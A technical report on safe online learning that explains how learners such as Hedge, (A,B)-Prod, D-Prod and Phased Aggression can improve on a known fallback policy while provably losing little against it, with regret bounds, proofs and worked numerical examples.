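# Safe online learning with a known fallback policy

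## The setting: a learner, a fallback policy and regret

Online learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another and adjusts after each outcome. The algorithm trains while in use, so it makes its early mistakes in the real system. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives predicting clicks on web banners, routing on a network and repeated games as examples.

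Many of these problems already have an acceptable solution, such as a network's routing policy, a hospital's standard treatment or a card player's equilibrium strategy. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) calls such a solution a baseline, and other papers call it a default arm or safe comparator. This report uses the term *fallback policy* for a known, fixed, possibly randomised rule that the algorithm can play at any time. Safe online learning, in this sense, studies how an algorithm can try to improve on the fallback while provably losing little against it. "Safe" refers only to total loss compared with the fallback's, so a safe algorithm may still perform badly if the fallback does.

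### One round of play

The algorithm, or *learner*, has A actions to choose from and plays T rounds, where T is the *horizon*. Each round t has four steps.

1. The learner chooses a probability distribution pₜ over the A actions.
2. The environment assigns each action a loss between 0 and 1. Write ℓₜ for the list of A losses.
3. The learner draws one action from pₜ and suffers that action's loss.
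4. The learner observes some or all of ℓₜ and computes pₜ₊₁.

The expected loss in round t is pₜ·ℓₜ, the average of the losses weighted by the probabilities. The fallback policy is a fixed distribution q over the same actions. It may put all its probability on one action, such as showing a default web page, or spread it over several, as in the equilibrium strategy of rock-paper-scissors, which plays each move with probability 1/3. Papers that use rewards instead of losses fit the same setting, with loss equal to one minus reward.

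The random draw in step 3 is essential. Orabona shows why with two actions and a learner that doesn't randomise. The environment can give loss 1 to whichever action the learner is about to pick and loss 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T, while one of the two actions has lost at most T/2. The environment can't assign losses this way if it can't predict the draw.

Step 4 has several versions. Under *full information*, the learner sees all of ℓₜ. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives finance as an example, since every asset's return is public whether or not the investor held it. Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the loss of the action it played. A website operator learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. *Regret Analysis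 of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) names clinical trials as the original motivation for the bandit problem. Each patient receives one treatment, so the researchers don't see how that patient would have responded to the others. *Semi-bandit feedback* is an intermediate case for actions that consist of several parts. A learner that picks a route through a network sees the delay on each link of that route, but not on the other links.

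The type of feedback matters a great deal when the learner has a fallback. A learner that plays only the fallback can still find out how good the alternatives are under full information, but under bandit feedback it learns nothing directly about actions the fallback never takes.

### Where the losses come from

In a *stochastic* environment, the loss vectors are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, so past losses help predict future ones. The difficulty of the problem depends largely on the *gap*, the difference in average loss between the best and second-best actions.

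In an *adversarial* environment, the losses may follow any pattern. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi picture a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every slot machine in every round. A guarantee that holds against such an owner also holds when demand shifts, equipment wears out or customers change their habits, and it requires no statistical model of these changes.

An *oblivious* adversary chooses the sequence of losses without regard to what the learner does. An *adaptive* adversary responds to the learner's past behaviour, as a poker opponent would. Even an adaptive adversary may normally know pₜ, but not the outcome of the draw, when it sets the losses for round t. Hu and colleagues call this condition non-anticipating in *Three Worlds*.

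Comparisons with the fallback are harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out. The learner may do about as well as the fallback would have done on the losses that arose, but the adversary chose those losses partly in response to the learner and might have chosen others if the fallback had run from the start. The comparison therefore does not show whether switching the learner on was harmless. A stricter measure, *policy regret*, accounts for such reactions, but the COMPASS-Hedge paper by Hu and colleagues cites a known impossibility result that policy regret grows in proportion to T against a fully adaptive adversary. Most results in this field therefore use the ordinary comparison on the realised losses.

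### Regret against a comparator

A *comparator* is any fixed policy u against which to measure the learner's total loss. The expected regret to u is

Reg(u) = E[ Σₜ (pₜ·ℓₜ − u·ℓₜ) ],

where the sum runs over all T rounds and the expectation covers the randomness of the learner and the environment. Two choices of u give the two quantities that matter here.

Setting u = q in the formula gives the **fallback regret**, which is the learner's expected total loss minus the fallback's. It is negative when the learner improves on the fallback.

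The **worst-case regret** is the regret against the best fixed action u on the least favourable loss sequence. Comparing with single actions is enough, because u·ℓₜ is an average of the actions' losses and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so every algorithm has regret of at most T. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) therefore notes that a bound proportional to T often counts as trivial. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

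Later sections distinguish *pseudo-regret* from *expected regret*. Pseudo-regret compares the learner with the action that is best on average. Expected regret, when papers contrast it with pseudo-regret, uses the action that turned out best on the realised losses, partly through luck. For example, if the losses of two actions are independent fair coin flips, every learner has zero pseudo-regret. Over 10,000 rounds, though, the luckier action's total loss is on average about 28 below the expected 5,000, so the expected regret is about 28. The two are equal when the loss sequence is fixed in advance. The distinction doesn't affect fallback regret, because q is a single policy chosen before play begins.

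### Hedge and mirror descent

The standard learner for full information is Hedge, also called exponential weights. It starts from the uniform distribution and after each round multiplies every action's probability by a factor that shrinks with the loss:

pₜ₊₁(a) ∝ pₜ(a) · exp(−η ℓₜ(a)),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The number η > 0 is the learning rate. A large η moves probability quickly towards the actions that have done well so far.

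*Online mirror descent* arrives at the same rule from another direction. It chooses the next distribution p to minimise

η p·ℓₜ + KL(p‖pₜ), where KL(p‖pₜ) = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a)/pₜ(a) ).

The left-hand term favours actions with low recent loss, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalises moving far from the current distribution. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives ln(p(a)/pₜ(a)) = −η ℓₜ(a) + constant, which is the Hedge update. Mirror descent is more general, because other penalties give other algorithms, but with this penalty it is the same as Hedge.

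The regret bound has a short proof. Let L(a) be the total loss of action a so far, and let W = Σₐ exp(−η L(a)). At the start W = A. In each round W changes by a factor equal to the pₜ-average of exp(−η ℓₜ(a)), and Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, caps this factor at exp(−η pₜ·ℓₜ + η²/8). At the end W is at least exp(−η L\*), where L\* is the total loss of the best action. Combining these facts and taking logarithms gives

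learner's loss − L\* ≤ (ln A)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln A)/η arises because the learner starts without knowing which action is best, and it grows as the learning rate η shrinks. The term ηT/8 arises because the learner reacts to losses that may reverse, and it grows with η. Setting η to order √((ln A)/T) balances the two terms and gives regret of order √(T ln A).

The constant depends on the proof and the tuning. The best η in the formula above gives √(T ln A / 2). *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) states a bound of √(T ln A) for a learning rate that decreases over time, which the learner can use without knowing T. Orabona derives √(2T ln A) from the general analysis of mirror descent. No algorithm can improve on the order √(T ln A) in the worst case.

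### What the bound permits against a good fallback

The bound covers the fallback q as a comparator, so Hedge's fallback regret is at most order √T, though the general guarantee gives no tighter bound.

With A = 3 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, the three versions of the bound are about 74, 105 and 148. Suppose the fallback always plays action 1, which loses 0.3 in every round, while actions 2 and 3 always lose 0.4. The fallback is then optimal, with a total loss of 3,000. Hedge starts with two thirds of its probability on the worse actions and, with the learning rate behind Orabona's bound, η ≈ 0.0148, moves it to action 1 only gradually. Its total excess loss is almost exactly (ln 3)/η ≈ 74, so it finishes near 3,074. A standard algorithm can therefore incur an excess loss of the order the bound permits, around 100, even on a very easy problem.

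The decreasing learning rate of Mourtada and Gaïffas reduces the excess on the same losses to about 7. They prove that Hedge with this rate has regret of order (ln A)/gap in stochastic environments, whatever the horizon, while Hedge with a constant rate still has regret of order √(T ln A) on easy problems. But the improvement depends on the losses being easy. In adversarial environments, as the COMPASS-Hedge paper notes, even algorithms that adapt to both kinds of environment can have regret of order √T against a trusted fallback. With bandit feedback, the optimal worst-case regret rises to order √(AT), which is 173 here before constants.

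An excess of 74 over 10,000 rounds is under 0.01 per round, which is negligible for many purposes. But it is a pure loss to an operator who could have left the old system running, and it is avoidable in principle. The lower bound of order √(T ln A) applies to regret against whichever action turns out best and does not rule out much smaller regret against one policy named in advance.

### Two senses of "known"

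Papers that assume a known fallback can mean either of two things.

The weaker assumption is that the learner can *execute* the fallback, meaning it has the distribution q and can draw actions from it. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, assume only this and a condition on how widely q spreads its probability. Their algorithm receives q as an input and estimates q's performance during play. The actual probabilities matter because, under bandit feedback, the learner must correct each observation for the probability of making it.

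The stronger assumption is that the learner also knows the fallback's mean reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue while doing so. The paper first assumes that the learner knows the existing site's mean reward, which is reasonable for a site that has run for a long time. It then drops this assumption for stochastic rewards and obtains regret of the same order. For adversarial rewards, it assumes that the default action gives the same reward in every round, a considerable restriction when the rewards of all other actions may change. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also gives the default arm a known constant reward, to simplify the analysis.

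If the learner knows the fallback's payoff, it can subtract what the fallback would have earned from its own reward to work out how much it can experiment. Otherwise, it must estimate the fallback's reward on rounds when it played something else. For this reason, methods that guarantee a fraction of the fallback's reward often assume the payoff is known, while methods that limit the fallback regret itself can usually work without that assumption.

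The learner can infer little about the alternatives from either kind of knowledge. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which studies actions described by features, explains why this is true of historical data. A company may have an excellent estimate of its current strategy's reward, but its records cover only the actions that this strategy took, so they may be of little use for predicting the reward of actions with different features.

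### Why playing the fallback is not enough

A learner that always plays q has zero fallback regret in any environment and under any feedback, but its worst-case regret can be proportional to T. In the three-action example, suppose the fallback always plays action 2 instead. It then loses 0.4 per round while action 1 loses 0.3, so its regret to action 1 after 10,000 rounds is 1,000.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as a loss of 0, a draw as ½ and a defeat as 1. The equilibrium strategy then has an expected loss of ½ per round against every opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, paper would win every round, so playing the equilibrium strategy for 10,000 rounds gives an expected regret of 5,000. Müller and colleagues note that in a symmetric zero-sum game, a player who sticks to the equilibrium loses no money on average but may never win any, whereas a player who runs a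 no-regret algorithm risks losing order √T and can win order T from a weak opponent.

Ideally, a single learner would have fallback regret that stays constant or nearly constant as T grows, and worst-case regret still close to order √T. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studied the two criteria together, measuring regret to the best action and regret to any fixed mixture of actions.

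## Deciding what to promise relative to the fallback

A learner that deviates from the fallback policy risks some loss, so the designer has to decide which kind of loss is acceptable and choose a promise to match. One operator may care about the total at the end of the year, another about never running short of cash, and another about every customer's experience.

To write the promises in the same units, let rₜ be the mean reward of the learner's action in round t, and let bₜ be the fallback's mean reward in that round. In an adversarial environment, these are the rewards the adversary chose. Since reward is one minus loss, the fallback regret is the expected sum of bₜ − rₜ.

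A promise must also specify how reliably it holds and when. It can hold *in expectation*, meaning on average over all possible runs, or *with high probability*, meaning on all but a small share of runs. It can cover the total after T rounds (a *fixed-horizon* promise) or the total after every round (a promise *at all times*).

### A small total loss

An additive promise limits the fallback regret itself:

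E[ Σₜ (bₜ − rₜ) ] ≤ C,

where C is a constant or grows with the logarithm of T. Müller and colleagues prove it with C = 1 under bandit feedback, provided that the fallback gives every action some probability. The bound holds in expectation and for a horizon that the learner knows in advance.

Their bound covers every loss sequence, so it also holds after each earlier round. Suppose some sequence left the learner more than 1 behind the fallback, on average, after 3,000 of 10,000 rounds. If all later losses were zero, the learner would still be more than 1 behind at the end, which contradicts the theorem.

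The logarithmic version suits an operator who doesn't know how long the system will run. In *Three Worlds*, Hu and colleagues bound the fallback regret at every horizon T. When each action is a single arm, the bound is 2(3 + ⌈log₂(2T/δ)⌉), where δ is the coverage, the smallest probability that the fallback gives to any arm. With δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the bound is 42, and doubling the horizon adds 2. For full information, their COMPASS-Hedge paper proves a bound of order log² T with no condition on coverage.

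These bounds hold for any horizon fixed in advance, but not for one that depends on the results. The *Three Worlds* guarantee, for example, explicitly excludes the case where an operator watches the losses and switches the learner off after a bad week.

### A fraction of the total, at all times

Conservative methods promise a fraction of the fallback's reward:

Σₛ≤ₜ rₛ ≥ (1 − ε) Σₛ≤ₜ bₛ for every t,

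where ε is the loss allowance. Wu and colleagues prove this with high probability for stochastic rewards and also give a version in expectation. To get from one to the other, they set the probability of failure to 1/T and tighten the allowance slightly. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the learner runs with an allowance of about 0.0999. Even if it earned nothing at all on the failed runs, the average over all runs would still reach 90% of the fallback's reward.

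The promise usually concerns mean rewards, because even playing only the fallback could break a promise about realised rewards measured against the fallback's mean. If the fallback's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, its first reward is 0 half the time, which is already below 90% of its mean. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) makes the restriction to means explicit. A promise about realised rewards is workable when the fallback's reward is constant, as Wu and colleagues assume in their adversarial setting.

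The *Reserve-Aware* paper also joins the fractional and additive promises in one formula:

B + Σₛ≤ₜ ( rₛ − (1 − ε) bₛ ) ≥ 0 for every t.

Here B is a reserve that the operator sets aside before learning starts. With B = 0, this is the fractional promise. A positive B also lets the learner run a fixed deficit, so it can experiment from the first round.

A weaker variant requires the fraction only after the last round. Wu and colleagues show that, for stochastic rewards, this relaxation can't improve the worst-case order of regret by more than a logarithmic factor. In their simulations, though, an algorithm bound only at the end did very well on expected regret because it could explore early, but it fell below the required fraction in the early rounds. That early shortfall might be acceptable to a company with five years of funding, but not to one that needs each month's revenue to pay salaries.

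### The same fraction in every round

The per-round promise doesn't let good rounds pay for bad ones:

rₜ ≥ (1 − ε) bₜ for every t.

A learner can promise that the expected reward of each action it chooses will not fall too far below the fallback's. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) uses this promise and assumes that the learner knows the fallback's expected reward. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) gives recommender systems as an application, since a recommendation that a user strongly dislikes does harm even if recommendations are acceptable on average. A learner that estimates rewards from noisy data can generally keep this promise only with high probability.

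Keeping the promise makes it hard to try anything new. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026), the learner adds a small random change to the features of the fallback's action. A small enough change can't lower the expected reward by much, but the result still gives some information about other actions. Small changes like this aren't possible between unrelated actions, such as four different web pages, so the first trial of a page with an unknown mean reward may break the promise.

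A promise is much easier to keep if it only has to hold on average over the learner's random draw. If rewards are never negative, a learner that plays the fallback with probability at least 1 − ε in every round earns at least (1 − ε)bₜ on average in each round, however bad the alternatives are. But an individual visitor can still get a bad page, because the promise covers only the average.

### A separate limit on cost

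The promises above use one quantity both as the goal and as the measure of safety. A hospital may instead want to maximise recoveries while limiting severe side effects. If cₛ is the cost in round s, the promise is

Σₛ≤ₜ cₛ ≤ C for every t, or cₜ ≤ c for each single round.

The method determines when the promise holds and whether it holds in expectation or with high probability. Hu and colleagues survey several methods in *Three Worlds*. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023) cap the total variance of the arms in each action and guarantee that, with high probability, every selected action respects the cap. Mahdavi, Jin and Yang (2012) require the constraints to hold only in aggregate across rounds and study how regret trades off against violations of the constraints. In bandits with knapsacks, each action uses up a limited resource. Constrained decision processes apply similar limits where actions change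 the state of the system.

Under a limit on fallback regret, a learner can offset later mistakes with earlier gains over the fallback, but under a resource limit it can't recover money or fuel it has spent. A resource limit also doesn't guarantee a minimum reward, so a learner could meet it while earning far less than the fallback.

### The promises on one example

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, the fallback earns 0.5 per round, ε is 0.1 and T is 10,000. One of the four alternatives has mean 0.6 and the other three have mean 0.4.

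The fallback earns 5,000 in total. The fractional promise requires at least 4,500, so it permits a total loss of 500. The permitted loss grows over the run, reaching 5 after 100 rounds and 50 after 1,000. The per-round promise permits a loss of 0.05 each round, which could also add up to 500, but it forbids the three actions with mean 0.4 because they fall below the floor of 0.45. The additive promise of Müller and colleagues permits an expected loss of about 1 over the run, the equivalent of earning nothing for two rounds.

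A run can keep any one of these promises while breaking another:

| Mean rewards during the run | Total loss at most 1 | 90% of the total at all times | 90% in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 in every round | Broken: 400 behind | Kept | Kept |
| 0 in the first two rounds, then 0.5 | Kept | Broken until round 19 | Broken twice |
| 0.5 for nine rounds, then 0 for one, repeated | Broken: 500 behind | Kept | Broken 1,000 times |

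The second run loses only 1 in total, but it does so before it has earned anything to offset the loss. From round 20, 10% of the fallback's total is at least 1, so a learner that is no more than 1 behind also keeps the fractional promise. With the logarithmic bound of 42, this happens from round 840. The fractional promise is therefore stricter than the additive one early in a deployment and looser later. A learner that earns the promised fraction in every round also earns it in total.

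The fractional promise also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 0.5 to every reward doesn't change the differences between actions, but it raises the fallback's reward from 0.5 to 1 and so doubles the permitted loss. The additive promise permits the same loss after the shift. An operator should therefore apply a percentage only to a quantity with a meaningful zero, such as revenue.

### Do fractional promises allow linear regret?

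The COMPASS-Hedge paper (Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that the fractional approach allows worst-case regret of order εT against the optimal policy. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) repeats the objection.

The constraint alone allows linear regret. In the example, a learner could earn 0.45 in every round and finish 500 behind the fallback and 1,500 behind the action with mean 0.6. The additive promise also allows linear regret to the best action, since a learner that always uses the fallback satisfies it. Because neither promise requires the learner to improve, both lines of research also prove a bound on regret to the best action.

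For stochastic rewards, Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps the fractional promise while its regret to the best action grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. The constraint adds a term to the regret bound that is larger when ε or the fallback's reward is small. Since the fallback can't have a higher mean than the best action, the same bound limits the loss against the fallback. The fraction of its allowance that the learner uses therefore shrinks toward zero over a long run. The bounds that Lin and Moothedath compare for per-round methods also grow as √T.

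So the objection is better taken as a reminder to check for the second bound than as a judgment on conservative algorithms.

 

The bound is specific to the algorithm, though, and researchers have to prove it again in each new setting. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learning from comparisons between two options. It shows that directly applying an earlier conservative method to this setting can produce linear regret, and it offers two algorithms that avoid this.

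The additive promise is still much stronger against the fallback. In the example, a loss of order √T is around 100 before constants, compared with 1. The experiments in *Prudent-Banker* are less clear-cut than the theory. They ran for 50,000 rounds with 100 actions and a fallback that put about 90% of its probability on the best fixed action. The new algorithm did better than a conservative version of a standard adversarial method, but Conservative UCB stayed slightly closer to the best action. Hu and colleagues attribute this to its default arm, which was the best action in hindsight, an advantage no real operator could count on. Even so, the experiment doesn't show Conservative UCB incurring the linear loss that the objection describes.

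### What promises about averages leave out

A bound on fallback regret can still allow a catastrophic loss. The bounds assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible loss in a round. If an ordinary mistake costs $1 and the worst possible one costs $1 million, a fallback regret of 1 permits an expected excess loss of $1 million. The per-round promise doesn't prevent this either, because it only constrains an action's mean reward. An action that gives a reward of 1 with probability 46% and 0 with probability 54% passes the test in the example.

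The COMPASS-Hedge paper describes a system for choosing medication doses that must never exceed a risk threshold if a patient reacts abnormally. But its theorem bounds the expected total loss relative to standard care, so small improvements for many patients could offset a serious injury to one. To enforce the threshold, the system would need a separate limit on each dose or a list of actions that excludes the dangerous doses.

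A promise relative to the fallback is only as safe as the fallback itself. If a standard treatment harms a group of patients that nobody has monitored, a learner can match it exactly and keep harming them. If conditions change and the fallback's reward drops from 0.5 to 0.1, a per-round floor set at 90% of that reward drops from 0.45 to 0.09. An operator who needs an absolute minimum has to state it separately and check that some available policy can meet it.

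An expected loss of 1 can come from a 10% chance of losing 1,000 and a 90% chance of gaining 110. A small average rules out frequent large values if the quantity can't be negative, but fallback regret can be, so large gains on some runs can offset large losses on others. An operator who will deploy the system only once may therefore prefer a promise that holds with high probability.

Even when a promise about mean reward holds with high probability, the reward actually received still varies by chance. If the fallback receives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each round, its total over 10,000 rounds has a standard deviation of 50, and about one run in six ends more than 50 below the expected 5,000. That shortfall is larger than the additive promise allows the learner to cause, and it occurs without any learning.

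### Matching the promise to the use

| Promise | Suitable use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss against the fallback stays constant or logarithmic | Long deployments and repeated games, where even a modest total loss matters | Holds on average over runs; under bandit feedback the fallback must cover every action or arm |
| At least (1 − ε) of the fallback's total reward at all times | A business that must protect its cash flow from the start | The permitted loss grows with time and depends on the zero of the reward scale |
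| At least (1 − ε) of the fallback's reward in every round | Services where each user's experience matters | Leaves little room to try unfamiliar actions and covers means, not outcomes |
| A separate cost stays under a limit | Side effects, energy use or spending | Requires a measurable cost and puts no floor under the reward |

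## Mixing with the fallback when every outcome is visible

Under full information, the learner can evaluate the alternatives while playing the fallback, so it only has to decide when and how much probability to move away from the fallback. Good rules for this keep the fallback regret near 1 at any horizon, but they make the worst-case regret somewhat larger.

### Why Hedge loses on a tie

Even-Dar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-action example. Action 1 loses 0 in odd rounds and 1 in even rounds, and action 2 does the opposite. Every fixed policy loses exactly 1 per pair of rounds, so every fallback loses T/2 over T rounds.

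Hedge ends with a higher total loss. It enters each odd round with equal probabilities and an expected loss of ½, then shifts about η/4 of its probability to action 1, just before action 1 loses. After the even round the two actions' total losses are equal, so Hedge returns to equal probabilities and the cycle repeats. Over 10,000 rounds, with the learning rate that minimises the bound for two actions (η ≈ 0.024), its excess loss is about 29. Adding the average of the two actions as a third action doesn't help, because Hedge still shifts too much probability between the other two.

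A lower learning rate shrinks the excess but makes Hedge slow to find a better action. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that tuning the learning rate can't remove this tradeoff. They call a rule a *difference algorithm* if, for two actions with losses of 0 or 1, its probabilities depend only on the current difference between the two totals. For any such rule, the worst-case regret multiplied by the regret to the average of the two actions is at least of order T.

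If action 1 is always better and the rule needs ρ rounds to raise its probability on action 1 from ½ or less to ⅔, it loses at least ⅓ per round during those rounds, so its regret is at least ρ/3. At least one step in those rounds must raise the probability by at least 1/(6ρ). The environment can bring the totals to that step, alternate across it for most of the game, and finally make the totals equal again. Each alternation adds at least 1/(6ρ) to the rule's excess loss, so the rule finishes with an excess of order T/ρ over both actions and every mixture of them. Constant fallback regret would therefore require ρ to be proportional to T, which would make the worst-case regret proportional to T as well.

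### Giving the fallback a larger prior weight

An obvious remedy is to start Hedge with most of its weight on the fallback. Enter the fallback as an extra action, and give each action a a prior weight π(a) in place of the uniform start. The usual proof then gives

learner's loss − L(a) ≤ ln(1/π(a))/η + ηT/8,

where L(a) is the total loss of action a. With a prior close to 1 on the fallback, the left-hand term almost vanishes for the fallback, but ηT/8 remains. A learning rate small enough to remove that term, of order 1/T, makes the bound for all other actions proportional to T. Kapralov and Panigrahy (2010), in *Prediction strategies without loss*, give the same warning: a concentrated prior alone buys a small fallback regret only with linear regret to the best action.

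A run of Hedge has only one learning rate at a time. A separate rate for each action would avoid the conflict, ideally giving a regret of about √(T ln(1/π(a))) to every action a. With a prior of 1 − 1/T on the fallback, the regret to the fallback would then be about 1. The regret to a single alternative with the remaining 1/T would be about √(T ln T), which is 303 for T = 10,000.

Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, made progress with a different algorithm. Follow the Perturbed Leader adds random noise to each action's total loss and plays the action with the lowest result. It also adds a penalty k = ln(1/π(a)) based on the prior π(a), so an action with a low prior generally needs a lower loss than the others to be chosen. The plain version has regret of order k√L, where L is the total loss of the best action, and a hierarchical version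 improves this to √(kL). *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) notes that, as a consequence, a learner with full information can have constant regret to one chosen action with little increase in its regret to the others.

### Updating on the difference to the fallback

A simpler method changes the update rule. Prod, a newer relative of Hedge, multiplies each action's weight by 1 − η·loss instead of by an exponential. Even-Dar and colleagues modified Prod into D-Prod, which multiplies each weight by 1 + η·lead, where the lead is measured over the fallback. The fallback's lead over itself is always zero, so its weight never changes.

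Sani, Neu and Lazaric (2014), in *Exploiting easy data in online optimization*, reduced the method to two weights, one for the fallback and one for a complete learning algorithm such as Hedge. Their version, (A,B)-Prod, is the easiest to analyse. Write p̂ₜ for the learned policy's distribution in round t, and let

dₜ = q·ℓₜ − p̂ₜ·ℓₜ

be its lead over the fallback in that round, a number between −1 and 1. The fallback keeps the weight 1 − η throughout. The learned policy's weight wₜ starts at η, with η at most ½, and follows

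wₜ₊₁ = wₜ(1 + ηdₜ).

The mixture weight is αₜ = wₜ/(wₜ + 1 − η), and the learner plays αₜp̂ₜ + (1 − αₜ)q. The learner trains the learned policy on the full loss vector in every round, even when it drew its action from the fallback.

The bound on the fallback regret takes five lines.

1. In round t the learner gains αₜdₜ on the fallback, because the share 1 − αₜ that plays q gains nothing. Let G be the sum of these gains, so that the fallback regret is −G.
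2. Let Wₜ = wₜ + 1 − η be the total weight. It changes by ηwₜdₜ, which equals ηαₜdₜWₜ, so Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ(1 + ηαₜdₜ).
3. The total starts at W₁ = 1. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + x) ≤ x gives ln W_{T+1} = Σₜ ln(1 + ηαₜdₜ) ≤ ηG.
4. The learned policy's weight never becomes negative, so W_{T+1} ≥ 1 − η.
5. Together, ln(1 − η) ≤ ηG, and therefore −G ≤ ln(1/(1 − η))/η.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of rounds. It is at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 for η up to ½, and close to 1 for small η. The learned policy is like a gambler who starts with a stake of η and can lose no more than that. Each unit of extra loss uses up roughly η of the stake, so the stake covers about one unit.

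The same total weight also limits the regret to the learned policy. W_{T+1} is at least w_{T+1}, which is η times the product of all the factors 1 + ηdₜ. Since ln(1 + x) ≥ x − x² for x ≥ −½,

ηG ≥ ln η + η Σₜ dₜ − η² Σₜ dₜ².

The learner's loss minus the learned policy's loss is Σₜ dₜ − G, which is at most ln(1/η)/η + ηT. With η = ½√(ln T / T), this bound is of order √(T ln T). For T = 10,000, η is 0.0152, the regret to the fallback is at most 1.01, and the regret to the learned policy is at most 428. The regret to the best action is at most the bound for the learned policy plus the learned policy's own regret. Sani and colleagues tune η with an upper bound on the fallback's total loss instead of T, which gives a better guarantee when the fallback rarely incurs loss.

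The difference-algorithm bound does not apply to (A,B)-Prod because its weights depend on how the totals were reached as well as on the totals themselves. When the learned policy goes one unit ahead and then one unit back, Hedge multiplies its weight by e^η and then by e^(−η), which returns it to its starting value. (A,B)-Prod multiplies the weight by 1 + η and then by 1 − η, a net factor of 1 − η². Each such swing shrinks the learned policy's share, so repeated swings cause the learner smaller and smaller losses.

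D-Prod starts each of the A actions with weight η/A. The proof for the fallback is the same. With η = √(ln A / T), Even-Dar and colleagues obtain constant regret to the fallback and regret to the best action of order √(T ln A) + √(T/ln A)·ln T.

None of the five lines requires q to be fixed, so the benchmark can be another learning algorithm. Sani and colleagues use this to pair a cautious algorithm with *follow the leader*, which always plays the action with the lowest total loss so far. Follow the leader does very well on independent random losses but can fail badly against an adversary. When it is the benchmark, the combination's total loss exceeds follow the leader's by at most 2 ln 2 on every sequence, and the combination keeps a worst-case guarantee from the cautious algorithm.

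The two roles aren't interchangeable, though. *Learning The Best Expert Efficiently* (2019) points out that the operator has to know in advance which algorithm might do unusually well and give it the protected role. If the other algorithm does unusually well instead, the combination can still have regret of order √T.

Orabona describes another approach, which uses *parameter-free* algorithms. These output a vector and have constant regret against always outputting zero. If the learner plays the fallback q plus this vector, always outputting zero is the same as always playing q, so the learner has constant regret against the fallback. The learner can also add the outputs of two parameter-free algorithms, and the sum keeps the better of their two guarantees, up to a constant. When the actions are probability distributions, the learner needs an extra step to ensure that q plus the vector is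 still a valid distribution.

### Phased Aggression: earning the right to deviate

Even-Dar and colleagues also give a method that treats the learning algorithm as a black box and changes the mixture weight only a few times. They introduce the idea with a simpler rule, BestWorst, which plays all A actions with equal probability until the best one is A·R ahead of the worst, then switches permanently to a standard algorithm whose regret is at most R. At the switch, the learner is at least R ahead of the worst action because it has been playing the best one with probability 1/A. It can lose at most R of this lead afterward, so it never finishes behind the worst action.

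When the benchmark is q, the learner has to deviate from q a little from the start. If it waits and plays only q before switching, it builds up no lead over q to offset the R it may lose afterward.

Phased Aggression mixes the learned policy with the fallback in phases. It needs an upper bound R on the learned policy's regret relative to any fixed policy over any run of up to T rounds.

1. Start phase 1 with a fresh learned policy and mixture weight α = 1/R.
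2. In every round, play α times the learned policy plus 1 − α times the fallback, and update the learned policy with all the losses.
3. Track the fallback's total loss in the current phase minus that of the best action in the current phase. When this reaches 2R, end the phase.
4. Double α, up to a maximum of 1, and start the next phase with a fresh learned policy.
5. Once α = 1, play the learned policy until the end.

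In phase k, the mixture weight is α = 2^(k−1)/R until it reaches the cap. The proof compares the learner with the fallback in completed phases and in the phase where play stops.

In a completed phase, the fallback is at least 2R behind the best action and the learned policy is at most R behind it, so the learned policy beats the fallback by at least R. The learner puts weight α on the learned policy and the rest on the fallback, so it gains at least αR = 2^(k−1) over the fallback.

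If play stops during phase k, the learned policy may be behind the fallback, but by at most R. The learner has then lost at most αR = 2^(k−1) in that phase. The earlier phases gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−2), which adds up to 2^(k−1) − 1. The fallback regret is therefore at most

2^(k−1) − (2^(k−1) − 1) = 1.

Suppose R = 100, a valid threshold for Hedge with three actions, 10,000 rounds and the learning rate of 0.0148 from the earlier example. There are then at most eight phases.

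| Phase | Mixture weight α | Least gain if the phase is completed | Most it can lose if play stops here | Fallback regret at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 32 | 32 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | – | 100 | −27 |

If play ends in phase 4, the four phases contribute at most −1, −2, −4 and +8 to the fallback regret, for a total of at most 1. A learner that reaches phase 8 has already gained at least 127 over the fallback and can lose at most 100 of that, so it finishes at least 27 ahead.

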